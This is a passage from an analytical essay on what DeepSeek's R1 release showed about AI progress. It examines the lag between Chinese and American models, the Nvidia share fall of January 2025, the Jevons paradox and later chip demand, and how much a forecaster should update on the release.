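Some researchers look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that models favour. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Shared phrases could also come from web pages that both companies used. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises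 distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. K3 could have copied some skills without acquiring others, but Moonshot could also have chosen to concentrate on other subjects.

Distillation probably helped some of the later Chinese models. The case that it explains R1 is much weaker, because R1-Zero learned to reason from automatic rewards.

### Why a stable lag fits both views

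A short and stable lag is what the algorithm-driven view predicts if followers can find methods that make up for a lack of chips. The compute-driven view can predict the same lag. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both increase theirs by a factor of G each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = log R / log G

Suppose G is 12 because compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year. A tenfold disadvantage then means a lag of 11 months. If imitation makes up a factor of three, the lag falls to six months, which is close to many measurements from 2026. It stays at six months as long as the ratio between the two labs stays the same.

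Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall ratio of computing power between American and Chinese labs had not changed much by April 2026. If so, Chinese models should have trailed by a roughly constant lag up to then whether algorithms or computing power drive progress, so observing such a lag barely favors either view.

The views predict different lags if the American compute advantage grows. If it rose from tenfold to thirtyfold and imitation still offset a factor of three, the formula would give a lag of 11 months. On the algorithm-driven view, the lag should stay near six months or shrink. A fair test would use the same private benchmarks throughout and report the difference in scores as well as the lag in months, because faster progress at the frontier can shorten the lag even if the follower's relative position doesn't improve.

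The evidence so far is mixed. R1 nearly matched o1 four months after o1 was announced, but Chinese labs took longer to catch up with o3. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model had surpassed o3 by December 2025, eight months after its release. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly above it. This fits Amodei's prediction that cheap early gains from reinforcement learning would soon run out, although the index is a stricter test than the few benchmarks on which R1 looked equal to o1. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese lab Z.ai, has also said that the gap may be widening, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. However, AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

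Chinese models would be stronger evidence for the algorithm-driven view if they reached new capabilities first rather than keeping up with American ones. But American companies built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index between 2023 and 2025. K3 leads in front-end coding, but that is one narrow field.

American measures against distillation could also slow Chinese labs, so a wider lag in 2027 would support the view that computing power drives AI progress only if those measures were not the main cause of the lag.

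## The fall in Nvidia's shares and the demand for chips afterwards

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the biggest drop ever for an American company according to NBC DFW. Many investors had concluded that if good models needed less computing power, the world would need fewer chips. Unlike most conclusions people drew from R1, this one could be checked against sales figures within two years.

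### The shares that fell and rose

The losses went well beyond Nvidia. Most of the figures in the table come from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025). The Amazon figure comes from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank.

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity generation | −28% |
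| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity generation, mostly nuclear | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Alphabet | Search, cloud computing and AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media and AI models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

Shares in Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which build servers or run data centres, fell by at least 8.7 per cent. Shares in the Dutch company ASML, whose machines make advanced chips, fell by 7 per cent, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*.

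Shares in the power company Vistra fell further than Nvidia's. A fear that companies would build fewer data centres explains this, but a fear of Chinese competition in AI models does not, because power companies don't compete with DeepSeek. Alphabet, which does compete with DeepSeek, fell much less, and Meta rose.

The rest of the market was fairly calm. The S&P 500 index lost 1.5 per cent, and shares in large American companies with low prices relative to their earnings or assets gained 1.7 per cent on average. CME Group noted that investors were also cautious before a Federal Reserve announcement and several big earnings reports that week. That caution may have made the fall somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to have affected chip makers and nuclear power companies in particular.

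Nvidia's shares regained most of the loss by late February, fell again with the wider market in the spring, and did not close above their 24 January level until June. The recovery time is weak evidence about DeepSeek, because American tariffs had a large effect on share prices during that period.

### What investors expected

In Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances*, the analyst Javier Correonero said the case for investing in AI suppliers had until then been the belief that "more spending led to better outcomes for AI models". DeepSeek's V3 and R1 seemed to break that link.

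A share price reflects an average over possible futures, so Nvidia's shares could fall 17 per cent without investors being sure that demand would drop. If investors came to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half of what they had expected, the shares should lose about a sixth of their value, or 17 per cent. High chip sales afterwards would show that the bad outcome didn't happen, but not that it had been unreasonable to worry about it.

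Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the day after the selloff that Wall Street analysts mostly considered it overdone. Brian Colello of Morningstar did not change his estimate of Nvidia's value. He doubted that the large cloud companies would pause their plans, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary paper, tried to separate the effect of DeepSeek from ordinary market movements. The method is an event study, which compares each share's actual return with the return one would normally expect:

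expected return = a + b × market + s × (small − large) + h × (value − growth)

The formula leaves out a small adjustment for interest rates. The last two terms are the differences in return between small and large companies and between shares that are cheap and those that are expensive relative to the companies' assets. The coefficients describe how each share usually responds. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market and the other terms are zero. If the market loses 2 per cent, the share should lose 3 per cent. If the share actually loses 8 per cent, its abnormal return is −5 per cent.

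Zhao added up the abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January and found an average of −4.6 per cent for AI providers and hardware suppliers. The average loss was much smaller than Nvidia's, partly because the group includes the whole American computer and electronics industry. The method may also understate the damage, because the DeepSeek sell-off pulled down both the market and expensive growth shares, and the formula counts both falls as normal.

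The study's main result is that, among companies that might use AI, those that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2 per cent relative to those that had not, or about $200 billion in total. The effect was larger for companies with less access to finance, which fits the explanation that these companies welcomed cheaper models. A similar comparison based on mentions of tariffs showed no effect. Investors thus seem to have expected both wider use of AI and lower profits for its suppliers.

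When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the S&P 500 again fell 1.5 per cent, but Nvidia fell only 4.6 per cent. Two rival Chinese labs fell the most, Zhipu (Z.ai) by 35 per cent and MiniMax by 17 per cent. Like R1, K3 was close to the frontier, but it was priced close to leading models, and Moonshot did not claim that its training was unusually cheap. Taboga therefore interprets the R1 release as news about how much computing AI needs and the K3 release as news about another competitor. The contrast supports this interpretation, though Taboga warns that neither set of returns measures a causal effect. A broader fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices in July 2026.

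### A month-old cost figure

V3's training cost of under $6 million alarmed investors in January, but DeepSeek had published the figure on 26 December 2024, a month before the shares fell.

R1 came out on Monday 20 January, when American stock markets were closed for a holiday, and shares traded for the other four days that week without a comparable fall. Specialists noticed the release at once, and the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) points out that *The Economist* published a briefing on DeepSeek before the market reacted. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public attention on 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. Another study of share returns, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), lists R1 twice in its calendar of AI releases, on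 20 January for the launch and on 27 January for its "market recognition".

Investors learned more between the two dates. R1's test results may have made V3's cost more believable, and outside experts had time to examine both models. But most of that information was available by 24 January. The newest development over the weekend was the app's popularity, which was unrelated to how much computing V3 had needed, and millions of new users would, if anything, require more chips.

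Investors were most likely reacting to information that was already public. If so, the size of the fall reflects how many people were paying attention and adds almost nothing to the evidence on DeepSeek's efficiency. Counting both V3's published cost and the fall in Nvidia's share price would largely count the same evidence twice.

### The Jevons paradox

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disputed the pessimists' reasoning before American markets opened. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote late on Sunday 26 January, according to GeekWire, and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Analysts at Bank of America made the same argument on Tuesday, Fortune (2025) reported.

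The paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he observed that Britain was burning more coal even though steam engines now needed less of it for the same work. Greater efficiency had made steam power cheap enough for many new uses.

Cheaper AI encourages more use, but not necessarily enough to raise spending. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, which costs it $1,000. If the price falls tenfold, to $1 per million, and the company uses five times as many tokens, it pays only $500. Its spending rises only if its use grows more than tenfold.

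Economists express this condition through the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the standard rule that total spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity ε is constant over a tenfold fall in price, use grows by a factor of 10<sup>ε</sup> and spending changes by a factor of 10<sup>ε − 1</sup>.

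| Elasticity | Growth in use after a tenfold price fall | Spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 0.32 times |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6-fold | 1.26 times |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 3.2 times |

Nadella gave no evidence that AI met the condition, and his company earned money by renting out computing power. The Kent Clark Center noted that the idea was convenient for technology companies and questioned whether demand would grow enough. The Economist also disagreed with him in its article *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*.

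Later measurements give Nadella only weak support. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. They estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and concluded that there was limited scope for the paradox. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that demand was inelastic overall, but it found signs of the paradox among very cheap and fast models, which developers built into so many products that total use rose sharply.

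These estimates probably miss part of the long-run effect. A company may need a year to design a product around cheap AI, and some products become possible only below a certain price. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that the demand curve for computing itself changes as the price falls. But better models can also increase demand at an unchanged price, which would not be the Jevons paradox.

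OpenRouter's traffic shows how hard it is to separate the effect of falling prices from other causes of growing demand. Taboga estimates that traffic grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. After this roughly 110-fold increase in eighteen months, total spending would have shrunk only if the average price had fallen by more than 99 per cent. But over the same period the models improved a great deal, and developers began using them for long tasks that consume far more tokens. The marketplace may also have won customers from other sellers. Taboga calls the growth in demand for computing "Jevons paradox in practice", but these figures don't justify attributing so much of it to falling prices.

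The argument also depends on how spending on AI translates into demand for chips. If better software lets each chip produce ten times as many tokens, fewer chips are needed unless use grows at least tenfold. If a seller instead cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit, each token takes as much computing as before, and any increase in use requires more chips. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference between R1 and o1 to profit margins, so R1's low price threatened chip demand less than it appeared to.

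### Chip sales since the release

Demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which comes mainly from AI chips and the equipment that connects them, has grown about three and a half times since the last full quarter before DeepSeek-V3 was released.

| Quarter ending in | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | About $31 billion |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion |
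| October 2026 | $107.6 billion |

The 2025 figure comes from NVIDIA (2025), which reported 66 per cent growth from a year earlier. The 2026 figure comes from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

The companies that run the largest cloud data centres bought more chips, although investors had expected them to cut back. Nvidia's sales to these hyperscale customers reached $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, up from about $35 billion a year earlier. Sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew faster, nearly tripling to $47.5 billion.

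Nvidia expects this to continue. It forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, excluding any sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*. By October 2026 it had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Long-term contracts for memory account for most of the latest increase. These commitments reflect what Nvidia expects to sell, so they are weaker evidence of demand than actual sales.

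Chips were in short supply in early 2025, so Nvidia's sales could have stayed high even if demand had fallen as the pessimists expected. Suppose customers want 150 chips and the manufacturer can make 100. If efficient software reduces what they want to 110, the manufacturer still sells all 100, and the fall in demand doesn't show in its revenue. The shortage becomes a weaker explanation for high sales as output grows, and by late 2026 Nvidia had greatly expanded its supply and still found buyers.

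A surplus of chips should show up in rental prices before it shows up in Nvidia's revenue, because customers order new chips well in advance but can often stop renting at short notice. If DeepSeek's methods had left many chips idle, cloud companies would have had to cut their hourly rates to rent them out. There was little sign of idle capacity in November 2025, when Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's revenue over the next year fits his statement.

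Some of the revenue growth may reflect more expensive chips rather than more chips sold. But investors who sold in January 2025 feared that Nvidia would earn less as well as sell fewer chips. On either measure, the prediction that cheaper models would soon reduce demand has failed so far, though it could still come true later. Business Today notes that investors still question whether AI companies can earn enough to justify their spending.

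### Why companies kept buying chips

The failure of that prediction does not prove that computing power drives AI progress, although some people take it as proof. If computing power does drive progress, demand should be high because companies need more chips for larger training runs and more experiments. But they would buy just as many if they only believed that more chips would give them better models. Colello compared the spending to a gold rush, in which shovel sales show how many people expect to find gold.

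A boom in AI use could also produce high chip sales whether algorithms or computing power drive progress, because AI companies typically use most of their chips for purposes other than training. Suppose a company has 100 chips, 30 for research and 70 for serving customers. If better algorithms make its models so useful that it needs three times as many chips to serve customers, it will buy another 140, bringing its total to 240, although its researchers have no more chips than before. Nvidia's revenue would rise sharply even though algorithms were responsible for all of the progress.

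Nvidia's accounts are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the accounts don't show how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers, or how much their models improve when researchers get more chips.

DeepSeek's own behaviour is a little more informative, because it knows its efficient methods better than anyone. It reportedly plans to use 160,000 Huawei chips. If most are for training, DeepSeek evidently doesn't believe its methods can replace computing power. If most are for answering users' questions, the plan is another example of the growing use of AI.

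## How far the release should have moved a forecast

By the end of January 2025, anyone following the news could know that a Chinese company short of chips had released an open model nearly as good as o1, four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek had also published the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model, though not yet the cost of turning V3 into R1. Call all of this together the observation O. The rule for updating on it is:

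posterior odds = prior odds × P(O if progress is algorithm-driven) / P(O if progress is compute-driven)

Every probability in the calculations below is an illustrative assumption, except where a named group of forecasters gave it.

### The choice of rival

Suppose a forecaster initially puts the probability that algorithms drive AI progress at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that O had a probability of 0.8 if algorithms do drive progress. That figure is below 1 because DeepSeek could have fallen short even if chips mattered little.

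If the rival view is that only compute matters and algorithms never improve, O was very unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.01 = 80, which raises the odds to 80 to 3 and the belief from 25 to 96 per cent. If the rival view includes the usual efficiency gains, O was fairly likely, say 0.6. The ratio is then about 1.3, and the belief rises only to 31 per cent.

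A forecaster unsure which rival is right can include both.

| View | Prior | Probability of O | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-driven | 25% | 0.8 | 0.200 | 34% |
| Compute-driven, usual efficiency gains | 65% | 0.6 | 0.390 | 66% |
| Compute-driven, no efficiency gains | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Each posterior is its row's product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.591. R1 leaves almost no probability on the view that allows for no efficiency gains, but that view already deserved a low prior, because serious advocates of compute had allowed for such gains since at least 2023.

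### How surprising R1 was

The result depends heavily on the 0.6, and forecasts made before the release offer a rough check. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year (*In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…*, 2024). The 88 participants' final forecast was 30 per cent. R1 took third place on 23 January 2025, less than four months into the period.

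A forecast of 30 per cent seems to suggest that 0.6 is far too high. But that forecast is an average over both views, and many pairs of probabilities produce it. With a 25 per cent prior on algorithm-driven progress, two possibilities are:

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.27 ≈ 0.30, with a ratio of 1.5

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.13 ≈ 0.30, with a ratio of 6

Belief in algorithm-driven progress rises to 33 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. An event can surprise everyone and still be weak evidence if it was about equally surprising on both views. The forecasters didn't give separate probabilities for the two views, so we can't tell from their 30 per cent which case applies. They were also predicting users' votes, which don't measure training cost.

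Other forecasters had expected strong Chinese labs. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), drew a forecast of 83 per cent and resolved as yes in May 2024. Dean Ball had bet that a Chinese lab would reproduce o1 within three months of its release, because the reasoning method is an algorithm that others can copy. He also denied that R1 showed that compute doesn't matter or that export controls were failing, even though he was sceptical of the controls.

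Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* that Ball deserved "Bayes points" for the bet, but that nobody should have expected R1 to come so fast and be so good. If Mowshowitz is right, the compute-driven view with normal gains might have given O a probability of 0.3. If the algorithm-driven view gave it 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 2.7 and belief in that view rises from 25 to 47 per cent. That is probably too much, because Mowshowitz was surprised by how quickly DeepSeek had copied o1, and someone who believed in algorithm-driven progress had no particular reason to expect the copy in January rather than in June.

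### One event counted five times

A forecaster could reach a much larger update by listing everything that seemed to favor algorithms: V3's low training cost, R1's low price, R1's performance close to o1's, DeepSeek's shortage of chips and the fall in Nvidia's share price. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2, the five ratios multiply to 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which raises a 25 per cent belief to 91 per cent.

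The multiplication is valid only if the five are independent under each view, so that someone who already knew about the low cost would be no more inclined to expect the low price. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is:

P(both) = P(cost) × P(price, given the cost)

Suppose all five signs appear if the base model is unusually efficient and none appear otherwise, and that such a model has a probability of 0.8 on the algorithm-driven view and 0.4 on the compute-driven view. Each sign alone then has a likelihood ratio of 2, but so do all five together, so seeing them all raises belief in the algorithm-driven view only from 25 to 40 per cent.

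Multiplying the ratios still overstates the evidence when the signs are less tightly linked to the base model's efficiency. Suppose each sign appears 90 per cent of the time when the base model is efficient and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The ratio for one sign is then 0.74 / 0.42, or 1.76. Multiplying five of those gives 17, but the true ratio for all five is about 2, because the signs can at most make the forecaster certain that the base model is efficient, and that fact has a ratio of 2.

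V3's efficient design explains its low training cost and part of R1's low price. It also explains much of R1's near-parity with o1, since R1 took little training beyond V3's. The low cost is interesting because of the chip shortage, so the shortage hardly counts as separate evidence. R1's performance adds some separate evidence, because an efficient base model doesn't guarantee a good reasoning model.

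### Why R1 drew the attention

DeepSeek published V3 and its cost a month before the panic. According to Second Thoughts, V3 made less of a stir because it caught up with conventional models just as the field had moved on to reasoning. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, said DeepSeek had been a big story in the industry since the holidays but reached Wall Street only in the last week of January. He had covered R1 the day after its release but admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" its effect on the wider debate.

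The app drew in the public, with about 300,000 downloads a day when it entered the top ten in Apple's American App Store, roughly as many as Anthropic's Claude had got in a month. Mowshowitz says it was popular because it was free, had no advertisements and let people watch the model reason, and because the panic itself brought more users.

*DeepSeek as a Power Object* (2025) describes DeepSeek using a term from the scholar Donna Haraway for things that people recognise as important but don't yet understand, and onto which they project their own concerns. On this account, most of the commentary revealed more about the commentators than about DeepSeek, so its volume is a bad guide to the strength of the evidence.

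Google's experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, got far less attention. Second Thoughts cites an investor, Deedy Das, who put its price at a seventh of R1's and considered it better in some ways. Google had plenty of chips. Anyone who collected all the cheap reasoning models of that winter would have found one from a company rich in compute and one from a company short of it, which makes cheapness look less like a product of scarcity. (Google may have been selling below cost, so its price isn't proof of efficiency either.)

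A forecaster who hears about a lab only because it did something striking has to account for the labs that didn't. Suppose 20 labs are short of chips, and each has an 8 per cent chance of a success like R1 if algorithms drive progress and a 2 per cent chance if computing power does.

| What the forecaster knows | Algorithm-driven | Compute-driven | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, chosen in advance, succeeded | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 |
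| At least one of the 20 succeeded | 0.81 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Exactly one of the 20 succeeded | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.2 |

People who followed the news knew roughly what the middle row assumes. In the last row, the 19 failures nearly cancel the success as evidence, because they would be more surprising if algorithms could easily replace chips. The ratio in the top row applies to few people, since few had singled out DeepSeek in advance. It applies better to Ball than to most people, because Ball first wrote about the company in May 2024.

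### Hypotheses that exclude each other

The two views, as usually stated, can both be true, because a lab may need a lot of compute to find a better method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, explains most measured algorithmic progress. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so any trend over time is also a trend over compute, and the effects of time and compute can't be separated using the historical record alone.

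One way to make the views exclude each other is to count all research compute together, including experiments and failed runs, and define

r = speed of frontier progress if total research compute stopped growing / speed if it kept growing as before

Progress is algorithm-driven if r is at least 0.5 and compute-driven otherwise. The threshold is arbitrary, but it puts every possible value of r in exactly one category. A method that researchers can find only by running ever larger experiments now counts in favor of compute.

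Ho and colleagues' estimates would put r at about 0.55 (0.3 of the 0.55 units of progress a year), just on the algorithm-driven side of 0.5. But those estimates hold training compute fixed and not the compute used for experiments, and some gains depend on scale, so the true value could be well below 0.5.

R1 is weak evidence about r because DeepSeek was following o1, its compute was limited but not frozen, and its total research compute was unknown. Followers should be able to match a recent model cheaply whether r is 0.3 or 0.7. With the hypotheses restated this way, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 should probably move closer together, which would bring the ratio below 1.3.

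### Observations that would count for more

| Observation | If r is at least 0.5 | If r is below 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with under a tenth of its rivals' total research compute takes a clear lead | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| A lab keeps level for two years while its compute stays flat and its rivals' grows tenfold | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 |
| A lab short of chips is the first to make a jump as large as o1's | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
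| A lab short of chips matches a four-month-old model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Labs lose half their chips and their lag doubles, with no change in distillation | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a forecaster's probability from 25 to 87 per cent, and one with a ratio of 0.25 would lower it from 25 to 8 per cent.

The website State of AI proposes defining a clear lead as first place on a major leaderboard of general ability. The lead should survive routine updates, and winning a narrow subtask isn't enough. That is a reasonable test of who is ahead, but it leaves out compute. A Chinese lab that came first using smuggled or rented chips would have shown that labs can get around export controls. The result would also be weaker evidence for the importance of algorithms if the lab had trained on its rivals' outputs, because the rivals' compute would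 have contributed to it.

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth as much compute, but didn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. Such a breakthrough from a lab short of chips would fit the third row of the table. R1 didn't come close to fitting any of the first three rows, because OpenAI had already made the reasoning-model breakthrough.

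### The updates forecasters recorded

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, an AI policy essay posted on 28 January 2025, contains the most explicit update from the time. It shortens the conventional estimate of China's lag behind the United States from about two years to 3 to 12 months. It also makes a "small update against compute governance" (controlling AI by controlling chips), because China may already have enough chips to build AGI (AI that can do nearly everything people can) and export controls may not have time to work. But it gives no probabilities, and it adds that more compute still produces a better model, so DeepSeek's methods might even make chips more valuable.

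R1's release could justify a large change in a forecaster's view of how far behind China was and only a small change in their view of whether algorithms or computing power drive progress. The chance of a model like R1 appearing four months after o1 might have been 0.05 if China was two years behind and 0.5 if it was less than a year behind. That ratio of 10 would take a forecaster who thought the two equally likely to 91 per cent confidence that China was less than a year behind. The corresponding ratio is only about 1.3 for the question of what drives progress.

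Forecasts of when AGI will arrive hardly changed after the release. The same essay reports that median dates on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market, were around 2030 and hadn't moved dramatically in recent months. In the discussion of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster logged 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, and attributed the April change to two versions of a forecasting model.

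Months later, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* criticized people who had dismissed Chinese AI for never admitting their mistake. The replies show how hard it is to establish afterwards that someone was mistaken. Connor Leahy, whom the post quotes as seeing no appreciable risk from non-Western countries, answered that he had been describing the situation two years earlier and had since updated his view. Another commenter pointed out that V3 and R1 hadn't advanced the frontier of capability. He thought they might have advanced it for a given cost, but that outsiders didn't know how efficient the leading American labs were. Ball's bet and the RAND question are more useful records, because both set a deadline in advance.
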